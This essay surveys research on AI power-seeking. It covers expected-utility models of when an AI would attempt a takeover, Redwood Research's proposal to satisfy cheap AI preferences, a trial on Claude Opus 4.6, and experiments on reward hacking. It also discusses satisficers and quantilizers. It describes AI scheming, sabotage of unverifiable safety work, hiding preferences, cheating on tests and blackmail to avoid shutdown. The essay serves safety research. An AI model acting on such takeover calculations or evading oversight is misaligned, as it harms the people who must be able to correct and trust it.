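In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve other ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, it is bound to be useful. Free birthday candles would be useful too, but nobody concludes from this that advanced AI will fill the world with robots carrying them.

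Tarsney admits that his first two propositions are elementary but argues that they are still interesting. They imply that some agents will make sacrifices or take risks for power, and they bring survival and information under a single principle. This answers the charge that the results are trivial, but it doesn't establish that the sacrifices and risks needed to gain power in the real world are small enough to be worthwhile. For an agent that is easy to please and already doing well, they may have to be very small.

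Gallow also proves a result that seems to conflict with Tarsney's. Gallow assumes that the randomly drawn utilities of all possible worlds have the same average, that each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and that they are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, an agent facing a one-off decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as leasing the building and not leasing it.

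The two results are compatible, because in a one-off decision each act gives the agent a single lottery, so neither act offers a larger set of lotteries. When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later. An agent that can take today's prize or wait to choose from many others is likely to wait, since today's prize is unlikely to be its favourite. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave less to chance, but none towards acquiring resources in general.

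An option that allows more choices can also make an agent less likely to survive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

Gallow's even odds no longer hold if we know that the agent is easy to please. Suppose each result has a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable to the agent, with a utility of 1, and a 10 per cent chance of being worthless, with a utility of 0. One act has a single certain result, and another leads to one of ten results with equal probability. The certain act is better 59 per cent of the time, the uncertain one is better 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise they tie. So in this example an easy-to-please agent is more likely to prefer a predictable course, such as renewing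 its present lease. If each result has only a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable, the 59 and 10 per cent figures are reversed, and the hard-to-please agent is more likely to prefer the gamble.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe depend on the third. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The box-keeper that needs 100 boxes would also seek some power but stop short of disempowering humanity, for a different reason. It wants insurance, and once it has that, it has no use for control over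 everything else.

Thorstad also objects to the counting of states behind results like Turner and Tadepalli's. In the earlier work that Turner and Tadepalli extended, shutdown is often a single state while staying on leads to many, so most ways of assigning rewards to states favour staying on. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it, which would be an easy way to make them safe. A sophisticated agent would more likely see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, and if it does, the number of states doesn't predict what it will do.

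The Pac-Man result has the same problem. Suppose we divide death into four endings that differ only in the colour of the ghost, and give each its own utility. Only two of the six endings now involve survival, so the average chance of survival falls from two-thirds to one-third, although nothing that matters to anyone has changed.

A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), adds that an agent acts on the values it has and isn't influenced by rearranged versions of them. Someone who would help an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, and most rearrangements of their values would favour one of the crimes. But their upbringing never made those other values likely, so their decency isn't a matter of luck. Thorstad thinks that an AI trained in reasonably well-chosen environments might be just as unlikely to end up with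 values that favour disempowering people. This depends on how reliable training is. Thorstad gives evidence that language models understand moral reasons, but that doesn't settle whether those reasons will motivate a far more capable agent.

Tarsney agrees with part of this. He thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and surroundings, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. The objection to counting also doesn't apply to his Proposition 2, which doesn't count arrangements of utility because it holds for every agent that has any preference between the outcomes.

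The argument is also vulnerable because an agent may care how it reaches an outcome as well as what the outcome is. If the box-keeper dislikes taking space that the neighbours need, then "100 boxes, with the building" and "100 boxes, without it" are different outcomes, and leasing the building rules out the second. The lease then no longer only adds to the agent's options. Tarsney accepts that if agents can have such aversions, no goal is certain to attract them all. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers who have trained an agent to avoid power know more than that, though they may not know how well the training worked.

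### The temptation of near-absolute power

The difficulty of comparing different kinds of power matters less if an agent could have nearly all of them. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position gives any agent, whether easy or hard to please, higher expected utility. Real agents will almost never have a chance at absolute power, but Tarsney shows that power close to it would be almost as attractive. He expects such near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it.

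An agent that is easy to please is more likely to have good prospects. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, the agent can't currently influence which one occurs, and it assigns utility 1 to outcomes it would accept and 0 to the rest. If it would accept 99 of them, its expected utility is already 0.99, and absolute power would add only 0.01. If it would accept only one, absolute power would add 0.99. Seeking power also has downsides when many others also hold power. Tarsney mentions the risks and the loss of options such as a quiet private life. An agent with only 0.01 to gain would have little reason to accept these downsides.

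But outcomes are rarely equally likely. If the only outcome the easy-to-please agent can't accept is its owner closing the warehouse, and there is a 90 per cent chance of this, its expected utility is only 0.1. Near-absolute power would then add almost 0.9, nearly as much as it would for the hard-to-please agent.

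## Having preferences met now, and what the agent stands to lose

If the owner credibly promised to keep the warehouse open, the easy-to-please agent would have much less to gain from power, even though it would still want the same things. Meeting an agent's preferences also gives it something it could lose in a failed bid for power.

### When a gamble on power is worthwhile

Suppose the warehouse agent could try to seize control of the company. If it fails, the owner switches it off and it gets nothing it wants. Call the utility of failure 0, the utility of success 1, and the utility of carrying on as it is *v*. If the attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, its expected utility is

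p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

An agent that maximises expected utility therefore makes the attempt only if *p* is greater than *v*.

A box-keeper that has its 100 boxes, and only slight doubts about them, might have a *v* of 0.99, so it would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success. If it had only 10 boxes, with no prospect of more, and valued each box equally, its *v* would be 0.1, and a 15 per cent chance would be enough.

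The agent with the growing quota has shipped all of today's orders, so it is completely fulfilled. But it holds only a thousandth of the space it could use in the years ahead. If it values every unit of space equally, its *v* is 0.001, and it would try to seize all of that space even if the attempt would fail 99 times in 100. An agent's restraint depends on how the future it expects compares with the one it could seize, and its fulfilment today may be a poor guide to that.

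How much an owner must provide to restrain an agent depends on the agent's utility curve. Suppose success would bring 1,000 buildings and failure would leave the agent with none. For the four curves described earlier, the thresholds are:

| Utility curve | Threshold with one building | Buildings needed for a threshold of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat after one building | 1 | 0.99 |
| Bounded but always rising | 0.63 | 4.6 |
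| Logarithmic | 0.10 | 933 |
| Linear | 0.001 | 990 |

An owner can restrain the first two agents without giving up too much. To restrain the linear agent, the owner would have to give it 99 per cent of everything it could hope to seize, which would leave little to protect. The bounded agent is insatiable, but having five buildings makes it almost as cautious as the satiable one.

The rule applies only to bids that can fail. If the agent can take a building without risk, *p* is 1, and the agent takes it even if its *v* is 0.99.

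### Doubt about future deliveries

The box-keeper may have all its boxes and still suspect that the owner will take them away. If it is 90 per cent sure that the owner will keep providing for it, and expects to get nothing otherwise, its *v* falls from 0.99 to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. A 95 per cent chance of success would now tempt it, though it has as many boxes as before.

Doubt about the owner matters more when the agent needs the boxes for longer. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the owner stops providing, the chance that provision lasts ten years is only 60 per cent, and *v* is about 0.59 for an agent that needs the boxes throughout. But if the agent thought it was equally likely to lose control of the company in any given year after seizing it, success would also be worth only 60 per cent as much, and the threshold would return to 0.99. An owner therefore needs to be at least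 as likely to keep providing as the agent would be to keep control.

### A small preference that never runs out

An agent that wants 100 boxes and an ever better map is insatiable overall, because preferences add up, but it may be almost as cautious as one that wants only boxes. Suppose the boxes are worth 1 to it and all possible improvements to the map are worth at most another 0.01. When it has its boxes but no improvements yet, it has 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the threshold is 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99.

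This agent still takes a free building if it can use the space to improve the map. Meeting its main preference deters it from gambling but doesn't remove its interest in resources. The deterrence also depends on the ceiling of 0.01, because if better maps kept adding value without limit, a large enough prize would outweigh the boxes.

### Carlsmith's account of the choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked out in more detail what an AI would weigh up before trying to take over. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares the AI's best takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best plan that doesn't involve taking over. Besides the chance of success, the choice depends on four things:

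- *Non-takeover satisfaction* (N) is how much the AI values the best benign alternative.
- *Ambition* (A) is how much it values the position it would have after succeeding.
- *Inhibition* (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying.
- *Failed-takeover aversion* concerns how bad it finds failure. F below is the utility of failing.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that these combine in a simple way. If they just add up, the AI makes the attempt when

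p > (N − F) / (A − I − F).

The earlier rule is the case where F and I are 0 and A is 1.

Inhibition matters most for an agent that is already doing well, and even a weak inhibition can stop such an agent completely. Suppose the box-keeper dislikes forging signatures by 0.02. With a *v* of 0.99, its threshold becomes 0.99 / 0.98, which is more than 1, so no chance of success is high enough for it to forge them. When it has only 10 boxes, the same dislike raises its threshold just from 0.1 to 0.102.

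What the agent would lose by failing matters just as much. The agent that wants boxes and a better map had a threshold of 0.99 because it would lose the boxes if it failed. If it had only a 1 per cent chance of losing them after a failed attempt, failure would be worth 0.99 and the threshold would fall to 0.01 / 0.02, or one half. If failure put nothing at risk, any chance of success would be enough. An owner who provides everything the agent needs, whatever it does, therefore gives it no reason to behave.

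In a later essay, Carlsmith applies the framework to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into the payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under another name. She might stay honest because she likes her job, because she thinks stealing is wrong, because she fears prison, or because money is worth less to someone on the run. Her employer can influence some of these reasons and also make the theft harder, so it doesn't have to rely completely on either her character or its security.

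Even a successful takeover attempt can also use up things the agent values. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip more thoroughly, but it would mean a month away from home. They can easily prefer to stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

Some agents never make this comparison. Carlsmith's framework covers AIs that plan, consider takeover as an option, and care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. Takeover doesn't help an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes and can't take over the world in that time.

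Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk could leave most of this out because they assumed an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI is unlikely to fail, and if it has a scruple about one route, it can look for another. A *v* of 0.99 offers little protection when *p* is nearly 1. If takeover is harder, these details matter, as they did when the box-keeper risked losing its boxes in a lawsuit.

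An AI's best benign alternative to takeover may involve getting rich. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett suggests that an AI could sell its labour and lawfully buy a huge number of paperclips, which might suit it better than a destructive war it could lose. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that this counts as non-takeover satisfaction, but won't much reassure anyone who also worries about a peaceful takeover. Barnett's suggestion gives even the stockpiler a reason not to steal, though it would still keep buying buildings.

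People disagree about how high *v* would be for real AI systems. A commenter on Carlsmith's framework guesses that such AIs would value the best benign alternative at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with people's. That may be too pessimistic if some of the things an AI wants are easy to give it.

### Redwood Research's proposal

In March 2026 Alex Mallen argued on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that training may leave an AI with preferences its developers never intended, and that some of these may take very little to satisfy. Mallen proposed that developers consider satisfying those preferences for as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously.

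The main example is an AI that wants a high score on each task. If it wants only the score, developers can assign it one. If it wants the score to feed into training, they can compute the training update and never use the updated model. Other preferences only look easy to satisfy. An AI might want influence over the model that does the company's most important work, or it might want a high score because the score would help it gain power later.

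Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food for reasons unrelated to morality, but a hungry person can still be good. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without doing these things.

Hunger can also be useful to whoever controls the food. A hungry dog works harder for its trainer, but only while it thinks obeying is the best way to get fed. If the trainer can't see it, or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby, hunger makes the dog more likely to disobey. Mallen thinks AI safety research often resembles these last two cases, because people can't check the work well and an AI may find it easier to make the work look good than to do it well.

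The proposal also gives a different ending to a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI called Alex wants reward and sometimes deceives its developers to get it. They punish the deception they catch, which teaches Alex to hide it better. Eventually Alex is strong enough to take control. In Mallen's version, the developers find that Alex wouldn't exchange a sure reward of 1 for any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of leaving it with 0. They promise Alex that reward after every task unless they catch it undermining them, with a small bonus for good work. Alex then has little reason to rebel unless it is more confident of winning than of getting the promised reward.

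To find out what payment a real AI would accept, developers would:

1. Choose a task like those the AI will do in normal use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for when they catch it misbehaving, such as no payment or an average score.
3. Choose how close to fully satisfied the AI should be, for example 0.99.
4. Look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of its favourite cheap outcome, with the neutral outcome otherwise.

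If the neutral outcome counts as 0 and the AI's favourite easily provided outcome as 1, the compensation in the last step is worth 0.99. The developers repeat this with other tasks, since an AI might want different things when programming than when chatting. They then compensate the AI whenever it appears to cooperate.

The measured 0.99 can be misleading because it compares the payment with the best cheap outcome, not with what the AI could get by seizing power. If control of the company were worth 100 times as much to the AI as its favourite cheap outcome, the same payment would give a threshold of only 0.0099. Mallen accepts that the procedure doesn't protect against ambitions the AI hides. It also works badly for a preference that covers all tasks at once, such as a wish for the developers to store the model permanently. The developers will either store the model or not, so they can't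 honestly offer it a different outcome in each experiment.

Redwood Research expects that meeting an AI's preferences would do more than weaken its motive to rebel. An AI might admit to odd preferences if doing so got them met. Its other motives, including any real wish to help, would have more influence over its work. Good treatment would also set a precedent for dealing with later AIs, and people might owe the AI good treatment anyway.

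A high *v* would also make the AI harder for someone else to recruit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from 2026, warns that if developers can satisfy an AI easily, their enemies can too. The box-keeper would help a rival whose promise of 100 boxes had a 20 per cent chance of coming true if its *v* were 0.1, but not if its *v* were 0.99. However, if the rival seemed likely to defeat the developers, the AI would also trust the developers' promise less, so its *v* would fall when they most needed it to be high.

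### Offering Claude Opus 4.6 a donation

Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model read a draft of the proposal and then got an ordinary question about how the Stamp Act mattered to the American Revolution. It could also choose between a $50 donation to a charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

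In the first of two attempts, Claude chose the donation but said it did so because this seemed helpful and kind, not because it had a hidden desire. The choice was uninformative because Mallen had capped the second option at $50, which made the first at least as good. In the second attempt, the cap was $60. Claude refused to choose, denied having preferences of the kind described, and answered the history question. A summary of its reasoning includes the line "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up".

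An AI's denial that it has unintended preferences is very little evidence either way. An AI without such preferences would deny having them, but so would one that had just read about developers looking for them and thought it would be better not to have any. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might hide its preferences because it expects disapproval, fears losing responsibility, or doubts that it will get anything in return for revealing them.

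The last of these is plausible even in this small trial. In the transcript, Claude asks for the money to go to the Against Malaria Foundation, but according to Mallen's summary it went to GiveDirectly. This may only be a mistake in the summary, but the proposal depends on AIs believing they will get exactly what they were promised.

### Training a preference that developers can satisfy

Developers might be able to train a preference that is easy to satisfy, instead of having to discover one. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes such a preference, named after the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam. Training sometimes rewards cheating by mistake, and the hope is that the AI will then learn to want a good score on the current task, rather than learn to want power or become generally malicious.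 In normal use, developers would tell the AI that its score is already the maximum, so that it has no reason to cheat.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports a first test of this idea on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional assistant that mildly prefers to score 1 on each task and gains nothing from a higher score. Next, they gave it 200 examples in which PRISM-4 has no guaranteed score and cheats on a faulty programming test. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with one wrong test case, so that an honest program always failed and cheating earned the reward.

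On new problems, the model cheated about 10 per cent of the time when told that its score would be 1 whatever it did. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100 per cent of the time. A rival method asks the model to cheat during training so that it won't learn to cheat unasked. With that method, the model cheated about 50 per cent of the time, but the rate was close to zero if the request also described the exact form of cheating. The comparison is unfair to the rival method, though, because the models trained with it had no preparatory training.

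The low rate of cheating might come from a role the model learned rather than from a preference that has been met. In a sample from the 200 examples, the assistant reasons that it would write the correct program if its desire for a score were already satisfied. Without a guaranteed score, the model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. An AI that wanted both to help and to score well would have had no reason to do that. The test used only ten new problems and measured cheating on programs, not interest in money, computing capacity or control.

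### Three ways the proposal could fail

If all of an AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, Redwood Research expects the AI to attempt a takeover only if its estimated chance of success exceeds the value of what it receives multiplied by its trust that it will keep receiving it. The same calculation gave 0.891 for the box-keeper. An AI could still attempt a takeover if it has other preferences that take more resources to satisfy, is too confident of success, or distrusts the promise that it will keep receiving what it wants.

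The AI may also have preferences that are hard to satisfy, like the AI described earlier whose dangerous ambition made up 10 per cent of its motivation. Suppose fully satisfying its easy preferences is worth 0.9 to the AI and achieving its ambition is worth 0.1. If it would otherwise get only a tenth of that 0.9, satisfying the easy preferences in full raises its threshold for open rebellion from 0.09 to 0.9, which looks like a great improvement.

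But the agent may face no risk of being caught in much of its work. When it writes safety research that nobody can check properly, its easily satisfied preferences will be met whether or not it sabotages the research, so its choice depends on its more ambitious preferences. Before the easily satisfied preferences were being met, they would at least have pushed it towards whatever earned a high score.

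If the other 10 per cent were a sincere wish to help, meeting the agent's other preferences in the same way would leave that wish to guide its behaviour. Developers therefore need to know which preferences will remain once they have met the easily satisfied ones. That is harder than finding the easily satisfied ones, because it requires showing that nearly all the unintended preferences are easy to satisfy.

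An AI may also be *confident of success* in taking over. Redwood Research doubts that a vastly superhuman AI would remain content under human control unless it mostly shared its developers' aims. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that such an AI might take over to secure something its developers would gladly have given it. An AI with a *v* of 0.891 and a 95 per cent chance of success would attempt a takeover, even if it only ever wanted a high score.

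The AI might also be wrong about its chances of success. If it believes they are 95 per cent when they are really 30 per cent, it will make the attempt and probably fail, perhaps after doing a lot of damage. The procedure for finding a payment wouldn't reveal this problem, because it uses gambles with stated odds. An AI could handle those sensibly and still badly overestimate its own abilities.

Finally, the AI may *distrust its developers*. They control its training and much of what it reads, so it can't easily check its belief that they have always paid. It has the most reason to doubt them when they are about to stop depending on its cooperation. Redwood Research recommends paying even in experiments and setting up arrangements that make promises hard to break. Training the AI to believe its developers' promises would raise *v* too, but an AI that readily trusts such promises might also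 trust someone impersonating its developers.

### Less effort from a well-paid agent

An AI that gets nearly everything it wants may stop trying hard. Redwood Research says readers of the draft disagreed about this more than about anything else. Some couldn't see why it would happen, while others thought it would almost certainly make the proposal fail.

Carlsmith's later essay helps explain how this could happen. An agent that doesn't rebel can still choose between doing its task well and doing it badly. Suppose the warehouse agent gets 0.99 utility for staying out of trouble and another 0.01 for shipping every order. If it dislikes effort enough that the work takes away 0.02, it will idle. If it doesn't mind effort, it should work as hard as before, because even a small bonus is worth having.

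Real systems may not reason so neatly. Mallen suggests that a desire for reward may keep an AI working after its program has failed for the tenth time. Once developers satisfy that desire, a preference for finishing quickly might take over. Redwood Research also warns that an AI might associate the skills it learned in training with seeking a score, and be unable to use them fully when its score is guaranteed.

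If performance does suffer, Mallen thinks this may show that the AI was less dangerous than developers feared. An AI that pursued reward ruthlessly would keep working for the bonus, so one that works less hard is perhaps not single-minded enough to seize power for a score. On tasks that are hard to check, the work might even improve, because the AI would no longer have a reason to make bad work look good.

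Developers could try to restore lost effort with more training, but that might undo the protection. Suppose losing its payments would be 50 times as bad for the AI as a successful takeover would be good. The AI would then need a better than 98 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If training it to work harder made it care ten times as much about gaining more, but no more about keeping its payments, the required chance would fall to just over 83 per cent.

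## Weak desires, low effort and settling for good enough

A well-rewarded agent may idle because gaining a little more utility isn't worth the effort. If all its desires were that weak, it might leave the building next door alone even if no one rewarded it for doing so. But a desire is weak only relative to something else, such as effort, a rule or a competing aim, and some of these shrink as an agent becomes more capable.

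### Weak compared with what?

Suppose a designer tries to weaken all the warehouse agent's desires by multiplying its utility function by 0.001. The expected utility of signing the lease falls from 0.75 to 0.00075, and that of carrying on as before falls from 0.6 to 0.0006. Signing is still better, so the agent still signs. As with rewards, any positive multiplier leaves the order of the options unchanged.

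To weaken the desire for space, the designer has to shrink it relative to something else the agent cares about. If space counts for a thousandth of what it did and the neighbours' goodwill counts as much as before, the agent will be much more willing to give up the building to keep that goodwill.

The multiplier does matter for an agent that chooses partly at random. A common rule gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where a larger β makes the agent favour high scores more strongly. With β at 20, the agent signs the lease about 95 per cent of the time. After the designer multiplies its utilities by 0.001, it signs about 50 per cent of the time. This makes the agent careless about its goals but not modest, because if nine of its ten options were ways to expand, it would expand about 90 per cent of the time.

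Random choice of this kind can still help when the scores are unreliable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. The better settings raised the rate of safe completion by 8 or 9 percentage points, from 43.8 per cent without selection. The softest setting lost most of this gain because it discarded useful information in the scores.

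### When effort gets cheaper

Suppose the second building is worth 1 unit to the agent, and the effort of arranging the lease has a disutility of 2. Leasing would leave it 1 unit worse off, so it stays where it is. A later version wants the building just as much and dislikes an hour of work just as much, but it can arrange the lease in a twentieth of the time, which reduces the disutility to 0.1. Leasing would now leave it 0.9 units better off, so it signs. To prevent the lease, the designer would have to make each hour of work more than ten times as unpleasant, and might have to increase the unpleasantness again after the next upgrade.

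Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about people who say they have no vast ambitions. They ask such people to imagine a genie that reliably grants what they really want and lists every side effect they would care about, and then to consider whether anyone could talk them into having it wipe out malaria. Someone who says yes had an ambition all along but found it too much trouble to pursue.

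A competing aim can restrain an agent more reliably than a dislike of effort. If the agent assigns a value of −2 to the neighbours' loss of the space, leasing still leaves it 1.1 worse off after the paperwork becomes easy. It might use its greater ability to find the neighbours somewhere else to go, which would be fine. But if it cares only about their complaints, it could hide who signed the lease. A firm rule against signing leases without the owner's approval works regardless of how much the agent wants the building, provided the agent follows the rule and can't find a way round it.

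People use "lack of desire" for at least four different things:

| Kind of low desire | How it restrains the agent | What could still lead the agent to lease the building |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight on a goal | Other aims outweigh the goal | The other aims no longer conflict with leasing |
| Cost on effort | Work lowers the agent's utility | The work becomes easy, or something else does it |
| Satisficing rule | The agent accepts any option above a threshold | Leasing passes the threshold and the agent happens to choose it, or nothing else passes |
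| No standing goals | The agent has aims only within a task | Someone gives it a task for which more space is useful |

### Intelligence without standing goals

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that AI systems have no goals of their own by default, however capable they become. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so animals' abilities developed to serve survival. AI developers select a network's numerical settings, design and training methods by how well the resulting system performs tasks, not by whether it preserves itself.

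Drexler uses "responsive agency" to mean applying intelligence to a task when someone sets one. A program trained to win a game need not want to play often, or at all. Drexler points out that Bostrom's argument about resources covers only systems that pursue final goals. A warehouse agent of this kind would have no reason to acquire the building next door between tasks.

Drexler accepts that goals can arise in other ways. Language models learn from text by and about people who want power and resources, and they may imitate those people. Reinforcement learning, design choices and commercial pressure can also produce goal-directed behaviour. He expects these risks to be easier to counter than a built-in drive, because developers can change the conditions that cause them.

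In reply to a mailing list post sharing Drexler's essay, John Clark objected that AI systems have already resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off. Drexler could attribute that behaviour to imitation or training. Clark also argued that a system needs at least temporary goals to do anything, which is harder to answer. If the owner tells the warehouse agent to have 200 boxes in stock by Friday, then until Friday it has a reason to lease more space, even if it will have no goals on Saturday.

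Owners may also set tasks with no end. In an online discussion, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), one commenter expects people to build AIs that they can tell to act in the world and make things go really well. An owner could tell the warehouse agent to keep making the business more profitable. The model might not need to remember this goal, because the surrounding software could repeat it every morning.

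Drexler's alternative is to divide large projects among several systems and people. For the warehouse, one model could compare sites, the owner could choose one, a second model could arrange the lease within a fixed budget, and a third could check the result. This limits each system's authority without limiting its intelligence, but a competitor that lets one agent do everything might move faster. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt says Drexler has written little about situations where people would want agents. He reads Drexler as describing what people could build, rather than predicting what they will.

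### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

A satisficer has goals, but it accepts any option that reaches its threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version that takes the first such option it finds, which can save a great deal of searching. In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Gummadi and Kumar (2024) designed learning programs that settle for good-enough behaviour when finding the best would take too much exploration.

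Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an AI that values each paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten, its expected total is at least nine. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, it doesn't need to keep recounting them.

Armstrong then argues that such an agent could easily stop being a satisficer:

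1. A maximiser with the same utility function can expect to do at least as well as the satisficer, because it never passes up a better option.
2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can therefore also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the work to that.
3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier option.

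The argument shows that the satisficer would *accept* becoming a maximiser, but not that it would want to. If it can also reach the threshold without changing, both options are good enough, and what it does depends on how it chooses between them, as with the Pac-Man satisficer.

A commenter on Armstrong's post describes a case in which the satisficer does have to become a maximiser. Sally needs an expected total of nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and get ten, for an expected total of nine, so she rewrites herself as one.

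But Sally has to do this only because she can't commit to a plan. If she could decide before the toss to refuse the nine and stick to that decision, she would reach her threshold without becoming a maximiser. In other situations, where several plans are good enough, she could still choose among them as a satisficer.

The comments also show a difference between satisficing and having satiable preferences. Suppose a gamble offers a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, and otherwise nothing. The expected total is ten paperclips, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts it. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would much rather have nine for certain. It would also object to being replaced by an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible, because that agent would take the gamble. So an agent with satiable preferences may have a reason to preserve them, while a satisficer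 may have no reason to preserve its rule.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A *quantilizer* starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction of them.

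Suppose a human warehouse manager who is short of space is equally likely to do any of 1,000 things. A quantilizer with a share of 10 per cent ranks them and picks one of the best 100 at random. If forging the neighbour's signature ranks highest, a maximiser forges it every time, the quantilizer once in 100 cases, and the human manager once in 1,000.

With a share of 10 per cent, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great, even if the utility function leaves that harm out. If a manager's decisions cause $50 of such harm on average, the quantilizer's cause at most $500 on average, or $5,000 with a share of 1 per cent. Ryan Carey (2019) explains in *When to use quantilization* that Taylor also proved that no other strategy can achieve a higher expected utility while offering the same protection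 against hidden harm. A strategy that made any one action much more likely than the limit allows would lose this protection, because all the harm might come from that action.

MIRI suggests that quantilizing could also deal with Armstrong's problem. Becoming a maximiser may be an easy way to satisfice, but it isn't generally a way to quantilize, and people would rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. The only protection is that people would rarely take such a step.

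This protection weakens when the quantilizer makes many decisions, or when managers often take the dangerous action themselves. If a manager would put an unrestricted maximiser in charge once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with a 10 per cent share would do so at most once in 1,000. But over 1,000 decisions, the chance that it would do so at least once could be as high as 63 per cent. If handing work to powerful AI agents became normal, and managers did it in one decision out of 20, the quantilizer might do it half the time.

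Repeated choices cause problems more generally. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can be up to ten billion times as likely as under the original distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the harm done at different steps is independent. This assumption could fail if an agent took control of a company through individually harmless steps.

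A quantilizer also needs a trustworthy distribution. One way to get one is to train a model to predict what people would do. However, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that relying on such predictions can be dangerous. They studied a closely related method, in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for departing too far from the predictions. In a new situation, a good predictor is uncertain about what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. The agent can then choose those actions without a large penalty.

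During the warehouse's first flood, for example, the model might assign a 1 per cent chance to a manager forging a lease, even if no manager would. A quantilizer with a 10 per cent share could then forge it up to 10 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly in their setting. They also trained an agent to stay close to Mixtral, an open language model, and the agent exploited Mixtral's uncertainty. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a predictor that asks people for help when it is unsure, but nobody has yet found a practical way to build the version with the theoretical guarantees.

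Google DeepMind's researchers expect satisficers and quantilizers to perform significantly worse than ordinary agents, and doubt that the added safety would be worth it. *MONA* (2025) notes that it is also difficult to judge what counts as good enough. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

Stopping short of the highest possible score can make an AI system's answers better as well as safer, but someone has to work out where to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. When the score is a flawed measure of quality, generating more answers at first improves the true quality of the chosen answer, then reduces it.

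### The lazy agent's hard-working servant

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither laziness nor satisficing would keep a very capable AI safe. Just as a lazy person might create a hard-working servant, a lazy AI could build another AI to do its job, or rewrite itself to stop being lazy. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they write that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". One of Armstrong's commenters worries particularly that this second AI might keep gathering resources long after its lazy creator has enough.

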